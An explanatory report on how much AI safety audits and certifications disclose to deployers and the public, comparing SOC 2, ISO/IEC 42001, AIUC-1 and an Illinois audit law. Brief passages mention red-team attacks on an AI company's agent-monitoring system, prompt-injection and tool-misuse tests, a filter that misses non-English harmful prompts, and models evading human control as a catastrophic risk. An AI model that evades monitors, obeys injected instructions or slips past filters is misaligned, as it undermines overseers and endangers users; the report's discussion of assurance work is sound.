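# How much detail AI safety attestations should disclose to deployers and the public

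## What an attestation says and who reads it

An attestation is an independent party's written conclusion on whether a claim, or a set of safety measures, meets stated criteria. Accountants issue attestations on many things besides company accounts, including greenhouse-gas figures and the computer systems that handle other organisations' personnel records. Independent reviews of AI companies are newer and much less settled. In March 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for three weeks to attack part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts this as the first assessment from inside a leading AI company and notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more.

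After an audit, somebody has to decide how much of it to publish. The auditor, the independent party that did the checking, could issue a summary certificate, which is a short public statement that the company met the criteria, with no account of the tests. Or the auditor could issue a control-by-control report, which lists every control, how the auditor tested it and what happened, including any failures. A control is a specific measure to reduce a risk, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or a rule on who may open sensitive files. The choice matters to deployers, the organisations that use someone else's AI system in their own products or work, and to the public, which may need something different.

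### The parts of an attestation

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants, publishes the main international rulebook for this work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). It covers assurance on anything except past financial results. It is still current because the IAASB's (2026) amendments, effective 15 December 2026, make only narrow changes to the rules on auditors' use of outside experts.

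An engagement under the standard involves three parties. The first is responsible for what is being examined. In AI, this is usually the developer, the company that builds the model or system. The second is the auditor, who examines it and may be an accounting firm, a certification body or an AI evaluation group. The third is the reader, who acts on the result. The auditor cannot be either of the other parties, and the developer may be one of the readers but not the only one. The engagement also needs a subject (such as the controls on a chatbot), criteria to judge it by, evidence, and a written report with a conclusion. The criteria might come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own safety policy. Readers must have access to them, because "the controls were effective" means little to someone who doesn't know what the controls had to achieve.

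Accountants use the word "attestation" a little more narrowly than this. For them, someone other than the auditor, usually the company itself, measures or describes the company's performance, and the auditor then checks that account. When the auditor does the measuring, as AI evaluators do when they run their own tests on a model, the IAASB calls it a "direct engagement". The difference is small for the reader, because an outsider has put a conclusion in writing either way.

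The US Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Enterprise Applications' Description of its HRConnect System* (2025) shows the parts of an attestation. HRConnect processes personnel transactions for all 10 Treasury bureaus and 32 other agencies, which together have more than 230,000 employees and contractors. The report opens with the opinion of an accounting firm, Saggar & Rosenberg. This is followed by the managers' signed assertion that their controls worked from July 2024 to June 2025, their description of the system, and a long section that lists ten control objectives with the controls, tests and results for each. The firm found the controls effective "in all material respects", where "material" means important enough to affect a reader's decision.

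The auditor did not examine the outside companies and offices that host the system and run the payroll, and that opinion holds only if the customer agencies operate certain controls of their own. Unlike a general-use report, which anybody may rely on, this is a restricted-use report, meant only for named or knowledgeable readers, here the system's managers, its customers, and those customers' auditors. The Treasury Office of Inspector General has nevertheless posted it on a public website, with "Controlled Unclassified Information" still printed on the pages.

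### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors give their conclusions at one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion in positive form. The IAASB's standard wording is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects", followed by the name of the law or other criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk of being wrong, and states the conclusion in negative form, writing that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the company fell short of the criteria.

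The two levels can require very different amounts of work. At the limited level, an auditor may rely mostly on questioning staff and looking for odd patterns in the figures, with little or no testing of controls. American accountants call the more thorough work an examination and the limited work a review. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* distinguishes them by how much evidence the auditor must obtain.

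Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. The Center for Audit Quality, an American industry body, describes it as "high but not absolute". CAQ (2022) also suggests that readers are more likely to misjudge the level of assurance when it is limited. One reason this may be true is that the standard allows limited assurance to range from barely meaningful to just below reasonable assurance, so two auditors could use the same negative sentence after very different amounts of work. The IAASB therefore requires the auditor to summarise the procedures behind a limited-assurance conclusion and to warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given.

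### Depth of work and depth of disclosure

The level of assurance reflects how many controls the auditor tested, how large a sample they used, and how far they took the company's word. It is separate from how much of that work the published document describes. The two are easy to confuse because a long report looks like the product of a thorough audit.

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may write a "short form" report with only the basic elements, or a "long form" report that can add detailed findings, the auditor's qualifications, the materiality threshold, and recommendations. The auditor must keep these additions separate from the conclusion and make clear that they aren't meant to weaken it. A one-page report and a sixty-page report can therefore rest on the same tests and give the same opinion. A longer report can even reflect less thorough work. Auditors ordinarily describe their work in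 more detail when assurance is limited, because a reader cannot interpret "nothing has come to our attention" without knowing where the auditor looked.

A report can also give full detail but no assurance. The IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) governs engagements in which an accountant carries out checks agreed with the client and reports the factual result of each. The accountant gives no opinion, and readers draw their own conclusions. Similarly, an AI evaluator might send a model an agreed set of harmful prompts and report how many it answered, without judging whether that number is acceptable or the prompts were well chosen.

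Audits of AI companies can vary in depth more than two levels capture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four. At the lowest, an auditor tests one system for a few weeks, mainly through a programming interface, and largely accepts what the company says about itself. The second takes months, and the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations and interviews staff across several departments. The upper two involve continuous access, and the highest adds methods designed to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged neither of these feasible yet. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that the lowest level would cost $300,000–$600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the upper two several million dollars a year.

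An auditor could sum up any of these engagements in one sentence. For the lowest level, Brundage and colleagues suggest "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", and the same sentence gives the length of the test and the means of access. Without those details, a reader could not tell three weeks of work from a year's. A certificate could disclose the depth of an audit on one page by giving the level of assurance, the period and the number of controls tested, though it would leave out the auditor's findings.

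### Four steps of public disclosure

Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure, from saying nothing to reporting in full. The levels are meant for evaluators who work inside an AI company, but they fit other audits equally well.

At the first step, the public learns nothing, not even that a review took place. The reviewers share their findings privately with the company and perhaps with others. This exposes no weak points or trade secrets and may make companies more willing to let reviewers in. The company might still fix the problems the reviewers found, but nobody outside can pressure it to do so.

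The second step is a statement that a review took place, giving the company's name and the review's purpose and dates. This prevents reviews from happening entirely out of sight. It also risks creating what Charnock and colleagues call a "false sense of security", because people may take the company's willingness to undergo a review as a sign that it did well.

The next option is a summary report, in which the auditor gives the scope, main findings, access received, limits of the work and recommendations, but not the detailed evidence. Readers can judge roughly how much to trust the findings, but they cannot check the reasoning. The report's usefulness also depends heavily on what it includes. A company might argue for leaving out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness.

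A detailed report adds the methods, the specific findings with their evidence, and the open questions. Outsiders can then separate well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, and other developers can learn from the failures. Such a report takes longer to write and clear for release, and is more likely to reveal a vulnerability. Companies may also be less willing to take part.

A summary certificate falls between the second and third steps because it adds a favourable verdict to the fact of a review but gives no supporting findings. A control-by-control report is one form of detailed report. At either of the top two steps, the company may have a right to remove sensitive passages before publication. The auditor can then publish a redaction statement on whether anything removed mattered to the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let the company block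 the findings altogether, so the public would know only that a review had happened.

### What each reader has to decide

A deployer chooses a vendor and then decides which safeguards to add. A brief verdict may help a good deal in choosing the vendor. Brundage and colleagues argue that shared audits would spare each buyer the cost of its own investigation, which would help most where the buyer has no AI safety staff. They add that an audit could help a deployer show it took reasonable care if harm followed. Deciding which safeguards to add requires more detail. The HRConnect opinion, for example, depends on controls that customers must run themselves, and a customer who saw only the word "effective" would not know what those controls were.

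Members of the public can use an audit, mostly through journalists and researchers, to judge whether a company keeps its promises, compare it with its rivals and press it to fix what failed. They rarely choose between vendors based on an audit, and they cannot add a second filter to a system that a bank or a hospital has bought. A regulator reads an audit to find out whether a company has broken a rule and what to do about it, and may have the power to demand documents that nobody else will see.

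Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and government bodies would receive a lightly redacted version, and everyone else would receive a standard summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair. A deployer would therefore see only the public summary unless its contract entitled it to more. Accountants may arrive at a similar arrangement by habit. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* quotes practitioners who expect AI reports to draw on SOC reports, the profession's existing reports on service providers, and in particular on the SOC 3, a version for general use.

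Any of these readers may misread what they receive. The expectation gap is the difference between what readers think an audit delivers and what it actually delivers. For example, a reader may wrongly take a favourable opinion to mean that every control worked, or that none will fail next month.

### An example with forty controls

Suppose a vendor sells an AI agent that answers customers' questions on behalf of shops and banks. An auditor examines 40 controls over a year, at the level of reasonable assurance, and 37 pass. The other three produce exceptions, cases in which the auditor's test found that a control did not work as described. In a control-by-control report they would look something like this:

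| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor removes system access when staff leave | Check the accounts of 25 departed staff | 2 still had access |
| A filter stops harmful requests | Send 50 harmful prompts not written in English | The filter missed 6 |
| The vendor holds an incident drill every quarter | Look for a record of each drill | The vendor skipped one |

The overall opinion is favourable because the auditor judges that, despite the three exceptions, the controls met the criteria in all material respects. If one of the exceptions had been material but contained, the auditor would have qualified the opinion with the words "except for".

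A bank wants to use the agent for customers who write in Spanish. The full certificate might read: "In our opinion, the vendor's controls met the stated criteria, in all material respects, during the year." The bank learns that an outsider examined the controls and was satisfied, but it has no reason to suspect a problem with languages. A rival vendor that passed all 40 controls could show the bank the same sentence.

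A summary might add that 37 of 40 controls passed and that the exceptions concerned staff access, content filtering and incident drills. The bank could then ask the vendor about those exceptions. Whoever writes the summary decides whether to mention that the filtering problem arose outside English, and "content filtering" would be an accurate description with or without that detail.

From the full table, the bank learns that the filter missed six of the 50 non-English test prompts, or 12 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 24 per cent, if the prompts fairly represent what the filter would receive in use. The rate for Spanish alone could be different. If 10 of the 50 prompts were in Spanish, they could account for all six misses or none. But the bank now knows to ask for the results by language, and it can run Spanish prompts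 of its own, add a second filter, or delay signing until the vendor has fixed the problem. The auditor weighed the exceptions for customers in general, but the second row may matter more to this bank than the rest of the report.

An attacker could learn from the same row that about one in eight harmful prompts in languages other than English got past the filter. If the vendor has not fixed the filter by the day of publication, the attacker could exploit this weakness immediately.

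## What assurance standards tell auditors to disclose

Businesses that buy software as a service already receive control-by-control reports about their vendors. The best-known American one is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which accounting firms issue under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The vendor pays for the examination, which covers its controls over one or more of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (roughly, that the system processes data completely and accurately). AI companies use these reports too. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, holds one, according to *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article on Limebear's own website.

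### A SOC 2 report, part by part

In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor judges only the vendor's description of its system and the design of its controls. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked over a period and, unlike in a Type 1 report, includes test results.

The auditor's opinion in a Type 2 report covers three claims: that the vendor described its system fairly, that its controls were suitably designed, and that they worked throughout the period. The AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* gives the test for the second and third claims. The controls must have provided reasonable assurance that the vendor met its "service commitments and system requirements", judged by the AICPA's criteria. The auditor therefore checks the vendor partly against promises the vendor chose to make.

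In management's assertion, the vendor's managers make the same three claims in writing. A customer learns few new facts from it, but the managers confirm that they have a basis for the claims.

Managers also write the system description, which covers the service and the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data behind it. Some of the information the AICPA requires in it could matter more to a customer than the auditor's opinion. Managers must disclose incidents that resulted from failed controls or caused a significant failure to meet the vendor's commitments, report significant changes during the period, and explain why they treated any criterion as irrelevant. Because the vendor writes the description, customers depend on the auditor to object if it is too flattering.

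The longest part of a SOC 2 report is usually the table of controls, tests and results. The auditor includes it so that each customer can work out what the results mean for its own business, as the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) explains. ISAE 3402 is an IAASB standard for similar reports on controls that affect customers' accounts. It requires the auditor to at least name the controls tested and describe the tests. If a test finds failures, the auditor must also give the sample size and the number and nature of the failures, even if the wider objective was still met. SOC 2 reports tend to follow the same pattern.

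Even in a control-by-control report, the auditor doesn't have to give the sample size for a control that passed, so a customer may not be able to tell how thoroughly it was tested. A row that reads "no exceptions noted" could rest on 25 items or 200. If a filter stops all 25 harmful prompts an auditor tries, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 11 per cent. If it stops all 200, that upper limit falls to about 1.5 per cent. (These are the failure rates at which a filter would stop every prompt in the test only one time in twenty.)

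The vendor also lists the controls that it assumes its customers run, which accountants call "complementary user entity controls". For example, a vendor can limit who logs in, but only the customer knows when an employee has left and should lose access. The auditor does not test these controls, and the opinion holds only if customers have them in place. The opinion on the US Treasury's HRConnect system has this condition. The vendor of a bank's AI agent might expect the bank to decide which accounts the agent can change and to review the conversations that the agent passes to staff. If the bank does not read the list, both tasks may be left undone.

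Managers choose which services and which of the five subjects a SOC 2 examination covers, whether it is Type 1 or Type 2, and how long the period is. When the AICPA introduced SOC 2 in 2011, accountants had no generally accepted minimum period for these reports. Two vendors with equally clean opinions may therefore have had very different things examined.

### Why accountants restrict SOC 2 and release SOC 3

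A vendor that wants something to put on its website can ask for a SOC 3 report. The auditor works from the same criteria as for SOC 2 but leaves out the tests and results. The AICPA has a third form, SOC for Cybersecurity, in which an auditor examines how any organisation, not just a service provider, manages cybersecurity risk. The forms differ mostly in what readers get to see:

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | SOC 3 | SOC for Cybersecurity |
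|---|---|---|---|
| Management's assertion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Description | Detailed, including controls | Short | Of the whole risk management programme |
| Auditor's opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests and results | Yes | No | No |
| Readers | Restricted | Anyone | Anyone, unless the auditor restricts it |

The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports more to ensure that readers understand them than to keep them secret. Existing and prospective customers, business partners and regulators may use a report if they know enough about the system, the risks to it and how it interacts with other companies. A deployer can therefore usually ask for the report before signing a contract. Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, notes that prospective customers may need the same information as existing ones to decide whether to outsource. The AICPA does not include journalists or ordinary members of the public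 among the permitted users.

Chris Halterman, who chaired the AICPA task force on the criteria, explained in the Journal of Accountancy that readers without some knowledge of the subject and of internal control may misunderstand the report, so the auditor and the vendor should agree to restrict its use. According to *SOC 3®*, AICPA & CIMA's page on the public version, SOC 3 reports "do not provide the same level of detail" and are "therefore" suitable for everybody.

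Halterman also mentioned that some vendors don't want to reveal the details of their controls, and SOC 3 lets them avoid doing so. This may be entirely reasonable, because a list of controls can help an attacker. But the argument that readers might misunderstand the details is supposed to protect readers, and vendors can easily use it to justify withholding details for their own protection.

The risk that readers will misunderstand the detail is also not a strong reason to leave it out. Someone who can't follow a table of tests may be just as likely to misread the word "effective", and a SOC 3 report contains nothing that would correct the mistake. Halterman conceded that SOC 3 would often not give readers the detail they needed. He cited no study of how readers respond to either report, so the rule reflects a professional judgement about readers and isn't evidence of what helps them.

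The AICPA allows some kinds of detail to be made public. In SOC for Cybersecurity, anyone may read a description of the company's whole programme for managing cyber risk, written to set criteria, but the auditor's tests and their results are left out. An AI developer could similarly publish a full account of its safeguards and an auditor's opinion on them, while withholding individual test results, such as a filter missing six of 50 prompts.

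### What ISAE 3000 requires at each level of assurance

The IAASB's general standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), requires much less detail than a SOC 2 report contains. The auditor must, at any level of assurance, identify what they examined and the criteria they used, describe any significant inherent limitations, and explain who was responsible for what. The report must also cover the auditor's independence and quality management, include an "informative summary of the work performed", and end with a conclusion, but it doesn't need a table of controls.

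If the auditor finds that the company fell short in some material respect, they must issue a qualified or adverse conclusion and describe what led to it. They can leave smaller failures out of the report. In the earlier example of a vendor with 40 controls, the auditor judged all three exceptions immaterial overall, so a report with only the required elements would mention none of them.

Apart from the wording of the conclusion, reasonable-assurance and limited-assurance reports differ mainly in the summary of work. In a reasonable-assurance report, the summary can be fairly brief because the reader can assume that the auditor did whatever a positive opinion requires. But for limited assurance, the standard calls an appreciation of the nature, timing and extent of the procedures "essential" to understanding the conclusion.

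The IAASB's guidance gives auditors considerable discretion over how much detail to include when they summarize their work. The summary should identify the limits on the work, and it may also name procedures that the auditor omitted but would ordinarily have performed for reasonable assurance. It doesn't have to recount the whole work plan, but it shouldn't be so short that it becomes ambiguous, and it shouldn't overstate the work. The right amount of detail depends on the engagement and on what readers expect from law or market practice, and there is very little market practice for AI audits.

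After a limited-assurance review of an AI developer, an auditor might reasonably summarize the work by stating that they interviewed six members of the safety team, read the year's incident log, and reran two of the developer's 30 evaluations, but did not test whether access controls worked. A reader would know not to rely on the conclusion for anything to do with access, but wouldn't know how the two evaluations came out. The standard requires the auditor to describe the work, but lets them decide whether to disclose each procedure's result unless that result is material.

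Those results belong in a long-form report. The auditor chooses the long or short form depending on which will communicate better with the intended readers. For SOC 2 Type 2 reports, the AICPA in effect requires the long form. ISAE 3000 has no general rule limiting detail to knowledgeable readers. An auditor may restrict a report, and must warn readers when the criteria serve a special purpose, but the standard does not prohibit publishing every test if the auditor and developer agree to it.

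### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation governs its AI. A certification body audits the organisation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that runs for three years, with a check every year. The certificate gives the organisation, the standard, the certification body, the dates, and the activities, products or services in scope. Anyone can ask the certification body whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers. The audit report, including any failures the auditors found, goes to the organisation.

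Further detail is in the statement of applicability, which the organisation must write as part of its management system. The standard's annex lists 38 reference controls, on matters such as assessing an AI system's impact, managing data and informing users. The organisation compares its own controls with this list and explains why it included or excluded each one. A deployer could learn from the statement that a vendor had excluded the controls on data quality, for example, and judge whether the reason was convincing. The statement contains no tests, so the deployer would not know how well the vendor's remaining controls worked.

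The statement belongs to the organisation, which decides who outside the audit sees it. Buyers can ask for it or require it in the contract, while the public normally sees only the certificate. In July 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that issue these certificates. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) lists public information, certification documents, confidentiality, and auditors' competence and impartiality among the standard's subjects. Tighter rules for certifiers could make the certificate more reliable, but it still wouldn't be a report on the organisation's controls.

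Even a very reliable ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would leave a deployer unsure whether a particular agent's safeguards work and how badly the agent fails when they don't. The accounting firm Sensiba points out that the standard measures neither. Sensiba sells audits against the standard and against the newer scheme it recommends for this purpose, so it has an interest in customers needing both audits. But its point is right, because a company can have a sound process for approving AI systems and still approve one with a weak filter.

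### AIUC-1 and its auditors

The newer scheme, AIUC-1, certifies individual AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Limebear counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half dependent on what the agent does. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Unlike the other schemes, AIUC-1 always involves attacks on the agent itself, in which testers try to make it leak data, invent facts, misuse its tools or obey malicious instructions hidden in what it reads (a "prompt injection").

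AIUC and its accredited auditors share the work of certification. According to the audit firm Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC staff look for gaps, help the vendor fill them and then test the agent, after which Schellman carries out the certification audit. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* gives the auditor a larger role. Sensiba gathers and reviews evidence from the start, writes the final report and sends it to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Sensiba says the auditors' evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. BSI, a British certification body, audits only the operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In all three accounts, the accredited auditor does not decide alone whether the vendor gets its certificate.

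This arrangement would make many accountants uneasy. According to Schellman, AIUC helps vendors put safeguards in place and then tests those same safeguards. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser adds that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. That is a fair answer for insured losses, but some harms covered by the standard, such as help with a cyberattack on a stranger, might never lead to a claim. Readers have more need to see the tests when they can't be sure how independent the tester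 was.

The vendor receives a certificate, a badge for its website and a full audit report with the test results. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, mention a 100-page audit report, and Limebear writes that the testing produces pass and fail rates for each risk category. The vendor largely decides whether anyone else sees these.

The public gets very little information. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) gives the automation company's name, the version of the standard (1.0), the date and a general description of AIUC-1. It doesn't identify which of UiPath's agents passed. Vendors' own announcements can be more specific about the product and the amount of testing. KPMG (2026) named its certified system, aIQ Capture, and reported more than 900 tests. ElevenLabs reported 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Neither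 announcement gives the number of failures. If one per cent of ElevenLabs' tests had failed, there would be about 58 failures, and their seriousness would depend on whether they were awkward remarks or leaks of customers' data.

Vendors also fix problems before the final audit, which is good for safety and fits the certificate's purpose of describing the agent that customers will use. But a reader of the certificate can't tell whether the agent passed at the first attempt or needed weeks of repairs, and an agent that needed repairs might be more likely to fail again after an update. AIUC requires new technical tests at least every three months to keep the 12-month certificate valid. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest. He also advises them to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit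 covered, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses what to submit.

Fin, a certified vendor of customer-service agents, gives buyers much the same advice. Its guide, *AIUC-1 Certification*, recommends asking for "the AIUC-1 report, not just the badge". A large bank can insist on seeing the report, but a small shop that signs up online probably can't, and it may have nobody who could read 100 pages of test results.

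In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC jointly announced a certification that they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). A deployer could benefit from seeing results on the vendor's company-wide controls alongside results on the agent's behaviour. But if the combined report keeps SOC 2's restriction on readers, the public will still see only the certificate.

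### Can a clean SOC 2 report leave out the model?

A common complaint about SOC 2 is that a vendor can get a clean report without anybody checking how its AI behaves, which is one reason to combine the two. Zeltser writes that SOC 2 doesn't cover the risks specific to agents. Limebear describes it as covering "infrastructure and processes, not AI behavior". Limebear's employer advertises its AIUC-1 certificate, so it gains if buyers believe this, but Zeltser reaches the same view despite being sceptical of AIUC-1.

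The rules partly support the complaint. Managers choose which of the five subjects to include, and none of the five is about what a model says or does. The closest is processing integrity, which might cover an agent that gives customers the wrong balance, but a vendor can leave that subject out. The auditor also judges controls against the vendor's commitments. If a vendor never promised its customers that the agent would refuse harmful requests, an auditor could find every control effective without sending the agent any prompts. In the example with 40 controls, almost any SOC 2 report on security would include the row on departed staff, but it might well omit the row on the content filter, and the bank would then not see that exception.

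A SOC 2 report can include controls on model behaviour, even though it doesn't have to. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, argues that companies can and should work AI risks into the existing SOC 2 framework, starting with their own risk assessment. If a vendor promises to block certain outputs and lists the filter among its controls, the auditor can test the filter like any other control. A deployer can't tell from a clean opinion whether the vendor did this, but can tell from the table of controls, which SOC 3 reports omit. This gives a control-by-control report a clear advantage over a summary certificate, because readers can see which controls are missing.

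The AICPA is revising the criteria. Its October 2026 draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some, add others, and introduce several "points of focus" on AI (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A point of focus is something the company and its auditor consider when deciding whether the company meets a criterion. The new ones include monitoring of models, attempts to manipulate models through prompts, poisoning of training data, and risks from automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although companies could adopt them sooner. A report on a year-long examination starting on 31 December 2027 would reach customers in about early 2029.

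The draft would make it harder for a vendor and its auditor to ignore the model, but it may not require them to test it. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the current criteria, a company's controls must meet each criterion as a whole but need not address every point of focus. If the AICPA keeps that rule, an auditor could consider prompt manipulation, accept the vendor's general security controls as sufficient, and issue a clean report without testing the agent's behaviour. The AICPA's last revision, in 2022, also changed the points of focus and guidance but not the criteria themselves, according to EY (2022).

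A second proposal deals more directly with disclosure. In November 2026 the AICPA asked for comments on new description criteria, the rules for what a vendor must write about its own system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These rules could matter to deployers as much as the control criteria. If they required vendors to state where a service relies on an AI model, who supplies the model and what the vendor has promised about its behaviour, a bank could compare that description with the table of controls and find out, before offering the model to its customers, whether anyone had tested it.

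## What AI laws and proposals would have auditors publish

SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are voluntary, and the vendor largely decides who sees the results. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. They will also have to publish the auditor's report, with redactions. California, New York, the European Union and the White House have all asked less of developers. Some researchers, and the head of one AI company, have proposed stricter limits on what developers can withhold.

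### What Illinois requires

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The rule does not cover a bank that deploys an AI agent, or most vendors that sell agents, because they build on somebody else's model.

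The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. The Act does not cover ordinary failures, such as an agent giving customers the wrong account balance.

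Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own policy for managing these risks. The framework covers how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. The auditor checks whether the developer met these requirements, so, as with SOC 2, the developer writes part of the standard that the auditor applies. A developer that writes a vague framework may get a cleaner report, because it is harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "test filters regularly" than a promise to hold an incident drill every quarter.

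The Illinois Act limits the audit to compliance with its section on frameworks, transparency reports and audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes the audit slightly too broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had complied even though it reported an incident late, unless the developer's own framework promised prompt reporting.

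The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
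- the lead auditor's signature

The Act calls for much more than a summary certificate, but not necessarily a control-by-control report. A "detailed assessment" of internal controls could be a table with a row for each control and test, or it could be four pages of general description. The Act also refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", without specifying reasonable or limited assurance, so readers would have to work out from the methodology section how thorough the audit was.

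The Act requires a description of "material deviations" and then an explanation of "any deviation". Levi and colleagues summarise this as requiring an explanation of each deviation, but the Act most likely means that the auditor must explain each material deviation and may choose whether to include smaller ones.

### Who controls the published version

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to post on its website a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". The Act does not require the auditor to write or approve the summary. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, but an accurate summary can still be flattering. Publishing the report alongside the summary protects better against this, because a journalist can compare the two.

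A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification" of what it removed, as far as those same concerns permit. A reader might find a blacked-out paragraph with a note such as "details of a weakness in a content filter, removed for public safety". Such a note is useful because a deployer could at least ask about filters. But the developer writes it, and the auditor doesn't have to state whether the missing paragraph mattered to the conclusions. Trade secrets may prove the broadest of these grounds, because almost any account of how a safeguard works could reveal something to a competitor.

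The Act may provide an indirect check on this. The redaction rule is in the same section as the other duties that the auditor examines, and the auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Next year's auditor could therefore review this year's redactions and report any unnecessary ones as deviations. That finding would come a year late, possibly from the same firm that wrote the original report, and auditors may not see this review as part of their job.

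Developers can also limit what the auditor takes away by restricting note-taking and copying, and by requiring the auditor to read documents on their premises. These precautions are sensible for material such as the design of a filter against bioweapons questions, but they could also leave the auditor with less evidence to quote. The auditor's report may therefore omit some detail even before anyone considers redactions.

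The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to publish a compliant report, and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company the rule covers, $3 million is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. A developer that wanted to withhold a report could afford the fine, although the publicity might harm it more.

Under Illinois law, the audit duty and the duty to have a framework both begin on 1 January 2028. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Since an auditor needs some months of activity to examine, the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

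### Can Illinois see the full report?

The state is entitled only to the redacted version of the report. The developer sends it to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. Either can also request access to the report, also "with redactions".

Another part of the Act suggests that lawmakers expected the state to hold the full text at least sometimes. It exempts from freedom-of-information requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report in either office's possession, along with the auditor's working papers. A developer might hand over the full report voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a copy would exist if a court ordered the developer to produce one.

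In Illinois, the officials who enforce the law may see only the redacted public report. This is a weakness in the law, because redactions are much easier to defend when an official has read the original and can object if they hide something embarrassing rather than secret. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives regulators the complete audit reports on large online platforms.

The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models to the state's emergency agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Deployers get no special access, but the Act would allow a developer to agree to a contract that could give a large customer the unredacted audit report.

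Federal law could change these requirements. The Act lets a developer comply by following a federal rule that the emergency agency has designated as equivalent, and that rule must include third-party audits at least as strict as the Act's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting" in its full name. If Congress requires audits, it will need to give the rules on publication as much attention as the rules on testing.

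### California, New York and the European Union

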